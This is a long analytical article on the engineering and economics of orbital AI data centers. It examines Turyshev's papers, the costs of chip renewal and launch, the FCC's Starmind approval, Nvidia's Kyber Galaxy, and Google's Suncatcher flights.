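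Climbing there from 600 km requires a change in speed of about 660 m/s. With typical chemical thrusters, moving a 40 t satellite would take about 10 t of propellant, which would cancel the weight advantage. Moving only a detached 15 t reactor section would take about 3.8 t. Ion thrusters would use much less propellant, but they need electricity, so the satellite would have to start the climb while the reactor still worked or carry another power source.

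The planners of DRACO, a US nuclear rocket project, faced a similar restriction. The Messenger's *NASA, Defense Dept. to Launch a Nuclear Rocket to Orbit Earth* reported in 2023 that the reactor could not re-enter the atmosphere for about 300 years, until its fuel had decayed enough.

Satellites that fail before they can climb are a bigger problem. Meeting the low projection of US demand growth would take 17,000 one-megawatt reactors. If 1% of them failed in low orbit each year, 170 reactors a year would be stranded at altitudes from which dead satellites typically fall within decades. In 1978, the Soviet satellite Kosmos 954 fell with its reactor and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Turyshev's paper doesn't address whether the public would accept tens of thousands of reactors in orbit.

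### How far existing reactors are from this scale

The United States has not flown a fission reactor in space since 1965 (Lal and Myers, *Weighing the Future*, 2025). The 1965 reactor, SNAP-10A, produced just over 600 W and ran for 43 days. Turyshev's cluster would need about 2,000 times as much power, and would need it for years. The Soviet Union flew more than 30 reactors, but each produced only a few kilowatts.

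Since 1965, NASA has spent more than $20 billion on at least 12 programs to develop nuclear-powered spacecraft, according to Marfa Public Radio's *NASA wants to send a nuclear-powered spacecraft to Mars and beyond* (2026). NASA attributes the lack of results to poor execution rather than to a technical obstacle. DRACO ended in 2025 without a flight, as *Project CERES* (2026) notes.

SR-1 would be a large step forward, but its 20 kW is less than a sixth of the power that one of Turyshev's 100 kW nodes needs. The whole spacecraft weighs about 12 t, according to The Vanguard USA's *Sierra Lobo to build SR-1 Freedom Brayton power converter*. The reactor will also stay off until the spacecraft leaves Earth orbit, so the mission won't show how to run a reactor safely for years in low orbit.

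NASA's plans for a reactor on the Moon provide a better comparison of weight. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026) cites a NASA specification for a surface reactor that would produce 40 kW for ten years and weigh less than 6 t, or less than 150 kg per kilowatt. NASA has since raised its goal to at least 100 kW and aims to have a reactor on the Moon by 2030.

The orbital reactor would have to be far lighter. Subtracting the cool radiators from the nuclear version's 33 t leaves roughly 14 to 21 t for the reactor, shield, converters and hot radiator, or 11 to 17 kg per kilowatt of electricity. Larger reactors usually weigh less per kilowatt, but nobody has demonstrated a roughly tenfold reduction in flight. *Propulsion Trades for a 2035-2040 Solar Gravitational Lens Mission* (2026) calls for tests of representative power converters and large folding radiators by around 2030,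 and treats the reactor, shield, converters and radiators as one system.

SpaceX and Nvidia are developing computing satellites that will run entirely on solar power, according to Mediasat's *Nvidia unveils supercomputer for orbital data centers* (2026).

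## The hardware-renewal paper: replacing chips and the cost of computing

Solar arrays and radiators can stay useful for ten years or more, but AI chips become outdated much sooner. In *Compatible Hardware Renewal in Orbital Computing Constellations*, Turyshev compares ways of putting new chips into orbit and calculates the resulting cost per unit of computing. Universe Today reports that in his analysis the operator renews the computers about every four years, although the chips become outdated in about two.

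The operator waits to replace chips because they cost so much. If the best chips double their performance per watt every two years, a satellite that gets new chips every four years delivers, on average, 54% of the computing that the newest chips could do with the same power. Renewing every two years raises this to 72%, which is a third more computing for twice as many chips. By Forethought's figures, chips and servers make up about 70% of the cost of a data center, so the shorter cycle would raise total spending by about 70%.

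### Three ways to upgrade

The operator can replace the whole satellite, only the compute cartridges (which Universe Today calls modules), or only the AI chips, keeping the older memory and networking parts. The table sets whole-satellite replacement at 100 and converts Universe Today's percentages to that scale.

| What the operator replaces | Cargo | Computing delivered | Cost per unit of computing |
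|---|---|---|---|
| Whole satellite | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Complete cartridges | 57 | 100 | 90 |
| AI chips only | not given | 83 | about 104 |

Installing new cartridges takes 43% less cargo and costs 10% less than launching a new satellite. Replacing only the chips yields 17% less computing and costs 15% more than replacing the computers completely. The 15% must refer to cost per unit of computing, because Universe Today also reports that replacing only the chips saves some money on hardware and launch. The operator therefore spends about 5% less in total (1.15 × 0.83 ≈ 0.95) for 17% less computing. Together, these figures imply that replacing only the chips costs slightly more per unit of computing than replacing the whole satellite.

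#### Why 43% less cargo saves only 10%

Replacing cartridges instead of whole satellites saves money only on the rest of the hardware, because both options need the same new chips. A rough example uses Turyshev's 49 kg/kW satellite and two of Forethought's prices: $25,600 per kilowatt for chips and servers, and $195 per kilogram to build and launch the satellite. Replacing everything costs about $35,200 per kilowatt. Swapping cartridges avoids replacing 43% of the mass, or 21 kg per kilowatt, which saves $4,100, or 12% of the total. The cost of the robots that swap the cartridges would offset part of that saving.

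If building and launching cost $900 per kilogram, closer to the apparent price of a Starlink satellite, the same 21 kg would save 27%. Cheap satellites therefore weaken the financial case for keeping old ones in service, though the saving in mass stays the same.

#### Why new chips alone disappoint

An AI processor spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or other processors. A faster processor finishes its calculations sooner but waits just as long if those connections haven't improved.

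Suppose a job takes 100 seconds on the old hardware, 80 for calculation and 20 for moving data. If new cartridges double the speed of both, the job takes 50 seconds. If the operator replaces only the processors, it takes 60, because calculation drops to 40 seconds but moving data still takes 20. The satellite then completes 17% fewer jobs than it would with full cartridges, the same loss that Universe Today reports. These timings are only an illustration, but they show that a fairly small bottleneck can cause a loss of that size.

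The loss would also be smaller for a job that moves little data and larger for one that spreads a large model over many chips. Manufacturers now mount the fastest memory, called high-bandwidth memory, in the same package as the processor, so a new chip usually comes with new memory. In that case, the older network links would be the more likely bottleneck.

### Saving a model during training

Turyshev also considers what it would take to send a training run's checkpoints to Earth. According to Universe Today, a checkpoint for a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte. A checkpoint is much larger than the finished model because it also stores a more precise copy of each parameter and a record of how it has been changing. A common allowance is 16 bytes per parameter, which gives 1.12 TB, or about 9 trillion bits.

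Sending one checkpoint to Earth every hour takes an average of 2.5 Gb/s, or 1.2 times Turyshev's budget of 2 Gb/s per megawatt. Universe Today's article gives the same rate, as 149 gigabits per minute, but puts it at more than seven times the budget. Turyshev probably allows ten minutes for each transfer, which would require 14.9 Gb/s, or 7.5 times the budget. Even with the whole hour available, the link is too slow, because each checkpoint takes 75 minutes at 2 Gb/s.

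An hourly checkpoint is reasonable for a cluster of this size. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to Breakthrough Journal's *Data Centers Won't Be In Space Anytime Soon*. At the same rate per chip, the roughly 1,400 chips that one megawatt could power would have a fault every 35 hours. If each save stops the work for a minute, Turyshev's April formula gives a best interval of about 65 minutes between saves.

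Most checkpoints could stay in orbit. A 100 Gb/s laser could copy one to a neighboring satellite in 90 seconds, and that copy would be enough to restart the job after an ordinary fault. Sending one checkpoint a day to the ground would use about 5% of the link budget. If the operator then lost every copy in orbit, it would have to repeat at most a day of training. That would cost about $370,000, which is small compared with the cost of losing the satellites. This estimate uses the rate of $11.06 per H100-hour from *Checkmate* (2025), a paper on faster checkpointing.

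The problem also shrinks as clusters grow, because the link budget rises with power while the checkpoint size depends only on the model. A 10 MW cluster would have 20 Gb/s and could send the same checkpoint in seven and a half minutes. The budget of 2 Gb/s per megawatt is also strict compared with the 26 Gb/s that a single laser terminal can average in Turyshev's April paper. It makes more sense for very large systems that share a network. At 1 GW it adds up to 2 Tb/s, about 2% of Starlink's estimated total capacity.

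### Cargo for one gigawatt

Universe Today reports that a 1 GW system would need 320,000 new computer modules a year, weighing 12,000 tonnes in total. Delivering them would take 10 to 13 Falcon 9 flights a week, about four times SpaceX's current launch rate, or 2.3 Starship flights a week. If all 15 to 20 of the gigawatt campuses announced in the US were in orbit, maintaining them would require up to 80 times SpaceX's current launch capacity.

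The module count of 320,000 is much higher than the 74,000 a year that the design in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* would need. That design has 200,000 cartridges per gigawatt, with a quarter replaced each year in addition to the 12% that fail. The 320,000 is close to the August paper's total for planned replacements of every kind, including storage drives and pumps, which is at least 323,000 a year at this scale.

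The weight doesn't match cartridges either. Spread over 320,000 modules, 12,000 t is 37.5 kg each, more than the heaviest cartridge in the August design. But 12,000 t is almost exactly what an operator would launch by replacing whole 49 kg/kW satellites every four years. If the 12,000 t is for replacing whole satellites, replacing only cartridges would take 43% less, about 6,800 t, which is close to the August paper's middle estimate of 6,600 t. Universe Today may have reported the cargo figure for disposable satellites as the figure for renewable ones, or the new paper may use heavier modules.

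At either figure, renewal limits how large a fleet can grow, because it uses launches that could have added capacity. The 145 Starship flights a year that US regulators currently allow could carry about 14,500 t. If renewal took 12,000 t per gigawatt a year, a fleet of 1.2 GW would need all of those flights to replace its hardware. At 6,800 t, the limit would be 2.1 GW. Turyshev finds a similar ceiling in his October paper on space settlement. In his example, a settlement that receives 1,000 t of equipment a year never reaches its planned size, because old equipment wears out too quickly.

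SpaceX is seeking approval for up to 456 Starship launches a year from its Texas site, according to *Waste Not, Want Not* (2026), a PJ Media opinion column. The column's forecast is that these launches would add about 3 GW of computing a year. At 12,000 t of renewal cargo per gigawatt a year, 456 annual flights could maintain a fleet of only 3.8 GW. The forecast requires much lighter satellites and leaves out the cargo needed to renew the new capacity.

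### Orbit compared with Earth at $100 per kilogram

Turyshev's main cost result is that orbital computing would still cost 19 to 29% more than computing on Earth if launch costs fell to $100 per kilogram. Universe Today reports that the two would cost the same only where electricity on Earth reached about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is more than three times the industrial price in states like Texas and above California's price of about 21 cents.

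According to Universe Today, Turyshev assumes launch at $100 per kilogram, current electricity prices on the ground, and new computers about every four years. The article doesn't give his prices for chips and satellites, his interest rate, or the share of satellites he expects to fail. This comparison measures the cost of each completed calculation, so it includes the chips, unlike the cost test in his April paper.

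The gap and the parity price are consistent with each other. A kilowatt of computing that runs all year, with 20% extra power for cooling, uses about 10,500 kWh. Raising the price of electricity from 8 to 25 cents per kWh would add about $1,800 a year. This is in the middle of the $1,400 to $2,200 range given by a 19 to 29% gap on Forethought's ground cost of about $7,500 per kilowatt each year.

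By the same estimate, orbit would cost 1 to 9% more than a data center in California. But an operator facing high electricity prices could also generate its own power. By Forethought's figures, power from solar panels and batteries on the ground costs the equivalent of about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, so electricity at 25 cents would favor orbit only where the operator couldn't build a solar plant either.

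#### Why cheaper launches don't close the gap

Cheaper rockets don't lower the cost of chips or of building the satellites and robots. Bain & Company's *Orbital Data Centers Beyond the Grid* assumes that computing hardware costs about the same per kilowatt in orbit and on Earth. At Forethought's price, spread over five years, that hardware costs about $5,100 per kilowatt per year.

The table estimates how the gap would change with the launch price. It assumes the operator launches 12 kg per kilowatt each year, about the 12-year average, including the first launch, for the serviced cluster in the August paper. The ground cost is Forethought's $7,500, and only the $100 row comes from Turyshev.

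| Launch price per kg | Launch cost per kW each year | Orbit compared with Earth |
|---|---|---|
| $3,360 (Falcon 9) | $40,300 | more than 6 times as much |
| $1,000 | $12,000 | 2.6 to 2.7 times as much |
| $200 | $2,400 | 35 to 45% more |
| $100 | $1,200 | 19 to 29% more |
| $50 | $600 | 11 to 21% more |
| Free | $0 | 3 to 13% more |

Nearly all of the benefit of cheaper launch comes from getting the price down to $100 or $200. Below that, launch is such a small part of the total cost that computing in orbit would remain slightly more expensive even if launch were free. The last row is uncertain because a somewhat heavier satellite or a cheaper chip would bring its value to zero.

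PJ Media uses the same cost structure to argue for orbital data centers. It quotes a SpaceX watcher's estimate that launching a gigawatt of data centers at $100 per kilogram would cost $1.3 billion, compared with $30 billion to $50 billion for the chips. That estimate implies satellites weighing 13 kg/kW, about a quarter of what Turyshev expects, and leaves out the cost of building them. Low launch costs also don't make orbit cheaper than Earth, because a ground operator buys the same chips and doesn't have to launch them.

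#### Other estimates of the gap

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that computing in orbit now costs roughly four times as much as on the ground, and that the difference could fall to 30% within five years, according to Semafor's *The case for data centers in space*. The 30% figure is close to the top of Turyshev's range.

Some larger ratios of orbital to ground cost come from leaving out the chips. In July 2026, the estimated cost of a gigawatt over five years was $51.1 billion in orbit and $15.9 billion on Earth in a public model by Andrew McCalip of Varda Space Industries, a company that makes products in orbit, according to TechTarget's *When orbital AI data centers become business reality*. The ground figure is less than Forethought's $25.6 billion for chips and servers alone, so it presumably excludes them. Adding $25.6 billion to both sides would reduce the ratio from 3.2 to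 1.8, although the gap in dollars would stay the same.

Forethought's orbital data center, by contrast, costs 7% less than the one on Earth at the same launch price. Its very low construction cost, about $95 per kilogram, could explain the whole difference from Turyshev's result. At $300 to $375 per kilogram, still less than half the apparent price of a Starlink satellite, it would cost 19 to 29% more than the one on Earth, as Turyshev's does.

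#### When customers might pay more

As in April, Turyshev considers space-native processing the use most likely to be worth the higher price. Universe Today adds that orbital data centers could relieve a computing shortage if demand rose sharply or public opposition blocked construction on the ground.

In a shortage, speed could matter more than cost. Patrick Bowen, head of the optical-chip company Neurophos, told TechTarget that SpaceX doesn't need to be cheaper than Earth, only faster. A head start has value, but it would have to be very profitable to offset the higher cost of computing in orbit. Suppose an orbital data center opened a year before its rival on the ground, and both then used the same generation of chips until the end of the fourth year. The first year's profit would have to cover three years of higher costs. With a cost gap of 19 to 29%, the operator would need to earn about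 $13,000 to $16,000 per kilowatt in that first year, roughly twice what the computing would cost on Earth.

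## November and December 2026: press reports, approval and new hardware

Universe Today brought the series to a general audience almost seven months after Turyshev's first paper became public. The site covered the four papers in order between 25 and 29 November 2026. Its second article, *Robots, Not Astronauts, Will Have to Fix Space Data Centers*, appeared the day after the first.

The Russian newspaper Kommersant soon cited his cost estimate in *Nvidia и SpaceX построят орбитальный дата-центр*, a report on Nvidia's new space computer. The report gives his finding that an orbital data center would cost 19 to 29% more than one on Earth even with launch at $100 per kilogram, but leaves out his assumption of current electricity prices on the ground. It also quotes a Brookings Institution researcher's estimate that one orbital data center could need about 200,000 m² of radiator. That area would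 cool 80 MW of computing in Turyshev's base case, so the estimate is hard to interpret without knowing the data center's size.

### Errors in the coverage

Universe Today reports most of Turyshev's numbers correctly, but its first article contains two errors that change the meaning. One is the statement that US data centers could use 580 TWh of electricity over five years, when that figure is the high projection for 2028 alone. Spread over five years, 580 TWh would be 116 TWh a year, a third less than US data centers used in 2023.

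The other error is in the launch count. Universe Today calculates that launching 170,000 nodes would take almost 9,000 Falcon 9 flights over five years, or about 33 a week. At four nodes per rocket, it would take 42,500 flights, or about 163 a week. Universe Today seems to have divided by five twice, first to get 8,500 flights a year and then again after treating that figure as the five-year total. The correct weekly rate is close to SpaceX's record for a whole year, which was 165 orbital launches in 2025 according to *Nvidia ra mắt siêu máy tính cho trung tâm dữ liệu*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh.

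Even 42,500 flights is a low estimate. A Falcon 9 that lands its booster could probably carry only three nodes, which raises the count to about 57,000 flights. Turyshev also leaves out spare and gateway satellites, and he counts only enough nodes to meet average demand. If the computers ran at half their capacity on average, the operator would need twice as many nodes. The high demand projection, 461,000 nodes, would take about 115,000 flights at four nodes per rocket.

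The figure of 33 flights a week happens to be about right for Starship. If each flight carried 100 t, or 20 nodes, SpaceX would need 8,500 flights over five years. That is 1,700 a year, almost 12 times as many as US regulators currently allow.

#### The "physics wall"

Universe Today's headline for the first article refers to a "physics wall", which suggests a limit that no amount of money could overcome. The physical limits in Turyshev's paper, such as the law that determines how much heat a radiator emits, make an orbital data center large and heavy but not impossible.

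Whether general computing passes his test depends on cost and the data link, so the answer can change with the job, the launch price or the ground location. In the abstract, he calls space-native processing and edge computing "credible early regimes" and lists the conditions under which general computing could compete. Universe Today mentions both early uses only near the end of its article.

Universe Today also presents the paper as finding that companies rely on back-of-the-envelope calculations. Turyshev is more generous in his introduction, where he writes that the field has moved from conceptual arguments about energy to explicit spacecraft proposals. His citations include Google's study and SpaceX's application.

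### The approval of Starmind

On 25 November, the day the first article appeared, the FCC approved SpaceX's application for a constellation of up to one million satellites, which SpaceX calls Starmind. Five of the nine companies on a list of planned orbital data centers are American and need FCC approval, but only SpaceX has it so far, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

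In its February notice, the FCC (2026) quoted SpaceX's description of the system as a first step toward a civilization that can harness the Sun's full power, but the first deadline in the license requires SpaceX to deploy only one satellite within seven years. The table shows how quickly it would have to work after that if it only just met each deadline.

| Deadline | Satellites required | Average pace since the previous deadline |
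|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 137 a day |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 365 a day |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 a day |

SpaceX has just over 11,000 Starlink satellites in space. At the final pace, it would launch that many every 16 days, not counting replacements for old satellites. It loses the authorization if it misses the deadlines, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026).

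#### What the FCC decided

The FCC assigns radio frequencies and sets deadlines to stop companies from holding frequencies they never use. Radio matters less than usual for Starmind satellites because they would send their data by laser to each other and to Starlink. Voice&Data's *SpaceX gets US clearance for 1 mn orbital data centre satellites* (2026) explains that SpaceX may use the assigned frequencies only to control the satellites if the lasers fail.

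The FCC also accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris for satellites below 600 km, but SpaceX must file a final debris plan and apply again before it deploys any higher. Amazon's Kuiper Systems, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had asked the FCC to reject the application, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). The objections included the risk of collisions and failed disposals.

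The astronomers also worry that the computers' waste heat would add to the infrared background in some telescopes' observations. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026) reports their concern that the license doesn't formally require SpaceX to coordinate with the National Science Foundation, a US agency that funds research. The FCC concluded that the constellation serves the public interest and set aside environmental concerns as outside its authority, according to KIOS's *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026).

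The approval therefore removes a legal obstacle, but it is not evidence that the satellites can stay cool, last five years or compete on price. SpaceX warned investors in May that its plans for orbital computing might not be commercially viable, BGR reported. In April, the US Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, had named heat and collisions as significant challenges.

Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and author, told KIOS that launching a million such satellites was "a fantasy". He pointed to the physical limits on shedding heat, but accepted that many smaller satellites could together carry enough radiators, though this would be very expensive and difficult. Turyshev's position is similar, in that he considers the radiators possible but heavy.

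#### What the license implies for the design

The license allows orbits between 500 and about 1,000 km. Even dawn-dusk orbits at these heights pass through Earth's shadow for part of the year. Some satellites would fly at 30° to the equator and spend up to about 35 minutes of most orbits in the dark. In Turyshev's model, an ordinary low orbit like this adds about 17 kg/kW for batteries and extra solar panels.

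Starlink's capacity could also become a bottleneck. If one million satellites shared its estimated current capacity of 100 Tb/s, each would get 0.1 Gb/s. For a satellite with 100 kW of computing, that is about 1,000 bits per joule, less than a third of the earlier estimate for answering written requests. SpaceX would have to expand Starlink's links to the ground along with Starmind.

### Nvidia's computer for SpaceX satellites

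On 1 December, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a computer it designed with SpaceX for the Starmind satellites. Mediasat reported that it combines 72 Rubin AI chips with 36 ordinary processors and weighs about 0.5 t, with a first launch planned for 2027. SpaceX's May prospectus had given 2028 as the earliest date for its computing satellites.

Kyber Galaxy is a space version of a server rack that Nvidia already sells. Nvidia cut the rack's mass and volume to a third, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia and SpaceX Unveil Kyber Galaxy, a Half-Ton AI Supercomputer* (2026). The company also removed the cables, added radiation protection and chose materials that release little gas in a vacuum, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reveals an all-new Kyber Galaxy space data center AI system*. Nvidia cautions that some of the products are still in development and could change.

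#### Turyshev's figures applied to a Starmind satellite

According to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, each Starmind satellite has up to 250 kW of peak solar power and 110 m² of double-sided radiator. The table applies Turyshev's April assumptions to that solar array as an illustration, since SpaceX's batteries, overheads and allowance for aging may differ from his.

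| | Dawn-dusk orbit | 30° orbit |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 148 kW | 95 kW |
| Heat to shed | 185 kW | 118 kW |
| Satellite mass by Turyshev's range | 5.0 to 8.7 t | 4.8 to 7.2 t |
| Satellite mass at SpaceX's target | under 1.5 t | under 0.95 t |

The computer's weight is plausible on Turyshev's figures. At 148 kW, 0.5 t is 3.4 kg/kW, near the light end of the 3 to 20 kg/kW he allows for computer packaging and the equipment that moves heat away from it. But the computer would use up a third of SpaceX's target weight, leaving less than 1 t for everything else. Even if the radiators and structure weighed nothing, the array would have to produce more than 250 W/kg, well above the 165 W/kg at the top of Turyshev's range for spacecraft arrays.

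The radiators look small for a dawn-dusk orbit. If both faces emit heat, they have 220 m² of radiating surface and could shed about 110 kW at 77 °C by Turyshev's formula. That is nearly enough for the 30° orbit, but to shed 185 kW they would have to run at about 116 °C, too hot for most AI chips. SpaceX plans to turn the radiators edge-on to the Sun, which would help. With a completely clear view of space and no absorbed heat, the same panels could shed 168 kW at 77 °C.

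Weight also determines how fast the constellation could grow. Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities, forecasts that SpaceX could have 5 GW of data centers in orbit by 2028, according to Mediasat. Launching them would take about 500 Starship flights at SpaceX's target weight, or 1,700 at the bottom of Turyshev's range. At the present limit of 145 flights a year, even 500 would take more than three years.

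#### What Nvidia expects customers to do with it

Nvidia proposes using Kyber Galaxy to run AI models for people on Earth and to analyze satellite observations near the satellites that collect them. The second use has better evidence. In *StarMind*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated the delivery of an urgent radar product, such as a map of ground movement. A network of computing satellites delivered it in 41 minutes, compared with 61 minutes for one satellite alone and 146 minutes for a computer on the ground.

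The satellites were faster despite their weaker processors because they spent less time waiting for contact with a ground station. Gong and colleagues find that processing data in orbit helps most when the original data is large and the result is small. Turyshev ranks space-native processing first for much the same reason. Gong and colleagues consider it unresolved whether such satellite networks can deliver consistent gains overall.

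Orbital data centers may be harder to finance than those on the ground. Lenders secured a recent $43 billion package for SpaceX with Nvidia's chips, but they could hardly repossess chips in orbit, as Engadget's *NVIDIA's 'Kyber Galaxy' GPUs* notes. If lenders charged more for that risk, orbital computing would cost more even if the satellites worked as planned.

### Google's booking with Blue Origin

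On 19 November, Blue Origin announced that its New Glenn rocket would launch a group of Google's Project Suncatcher satellites in the first quarter of 2029. Each would have roughly the computing capacity of one server rack, according to Mediasat's *Google signs deal with Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites* (2026). The companies have not disclosed the price or the number of satellites. New Glenn exploded in May, and Blue Origin has promised to fly it again before the end of 2026.

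SpaceX launched a prototype into orbit for Google and the satellite company Planet Labs on 1 October, and by 30 October its AI chips were running. Google's Gemma 4 model, running on them, answered a prompt from Earth with a haiku. This shows that the chips survived launch and can run a current model, but it is little evidence of how they cope with months of heavy work.

Google will next test the prototype under heat and radiation and plans to link two satellites in 2027, according to the Vietnamese news report *Google dùng tên lửa của Blue Origin đưa trung tâm AI* (Kiến Thức, 2026). CNA's *Google picks Bezos' Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites in 2029* adds that engineers are studying how to cool the chips without air.

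### What the flights could measure

These flights could replace some of Turyshev's assumptions with measurements, if the companies publish the results.

| Flight | Power and cooling | Failures | Data links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suncatcher prototype, in orbit | Chip temperatures under load | Radiation faults in Google's chips | Contact with the ground |
| Two linked Suncatcher satellites, 2027 | Two more sets of readings | Faults on two satellites | Laser link between satellites |
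| First Kyber Galaxy, 2027 | Large arrays and radiators | Faults among 72 AI chips | Sustained rate through Starlink |
| Suncatcher on New Glenn, 2029 | Several rack-sized satellites | Differences between satellites | Links within a group |

The first Kyber Galaxy flight would be the most useful test of Turyshev's mass estimate. If SpaceX published the satellite's launch mass and the power that reached its computers, anyone could calculate its initial mass per kilowatt.

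The yearly loss rate will take longer to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of satellites fail each year takes about 30 satellite-years without a loss, which a fleet of 30 could accumulate in one year. Aging will take longer still, and launching more satellites won't speed up the measurement, because solar panels and chips that fly in 2027 can't have a five-year record before 2032.
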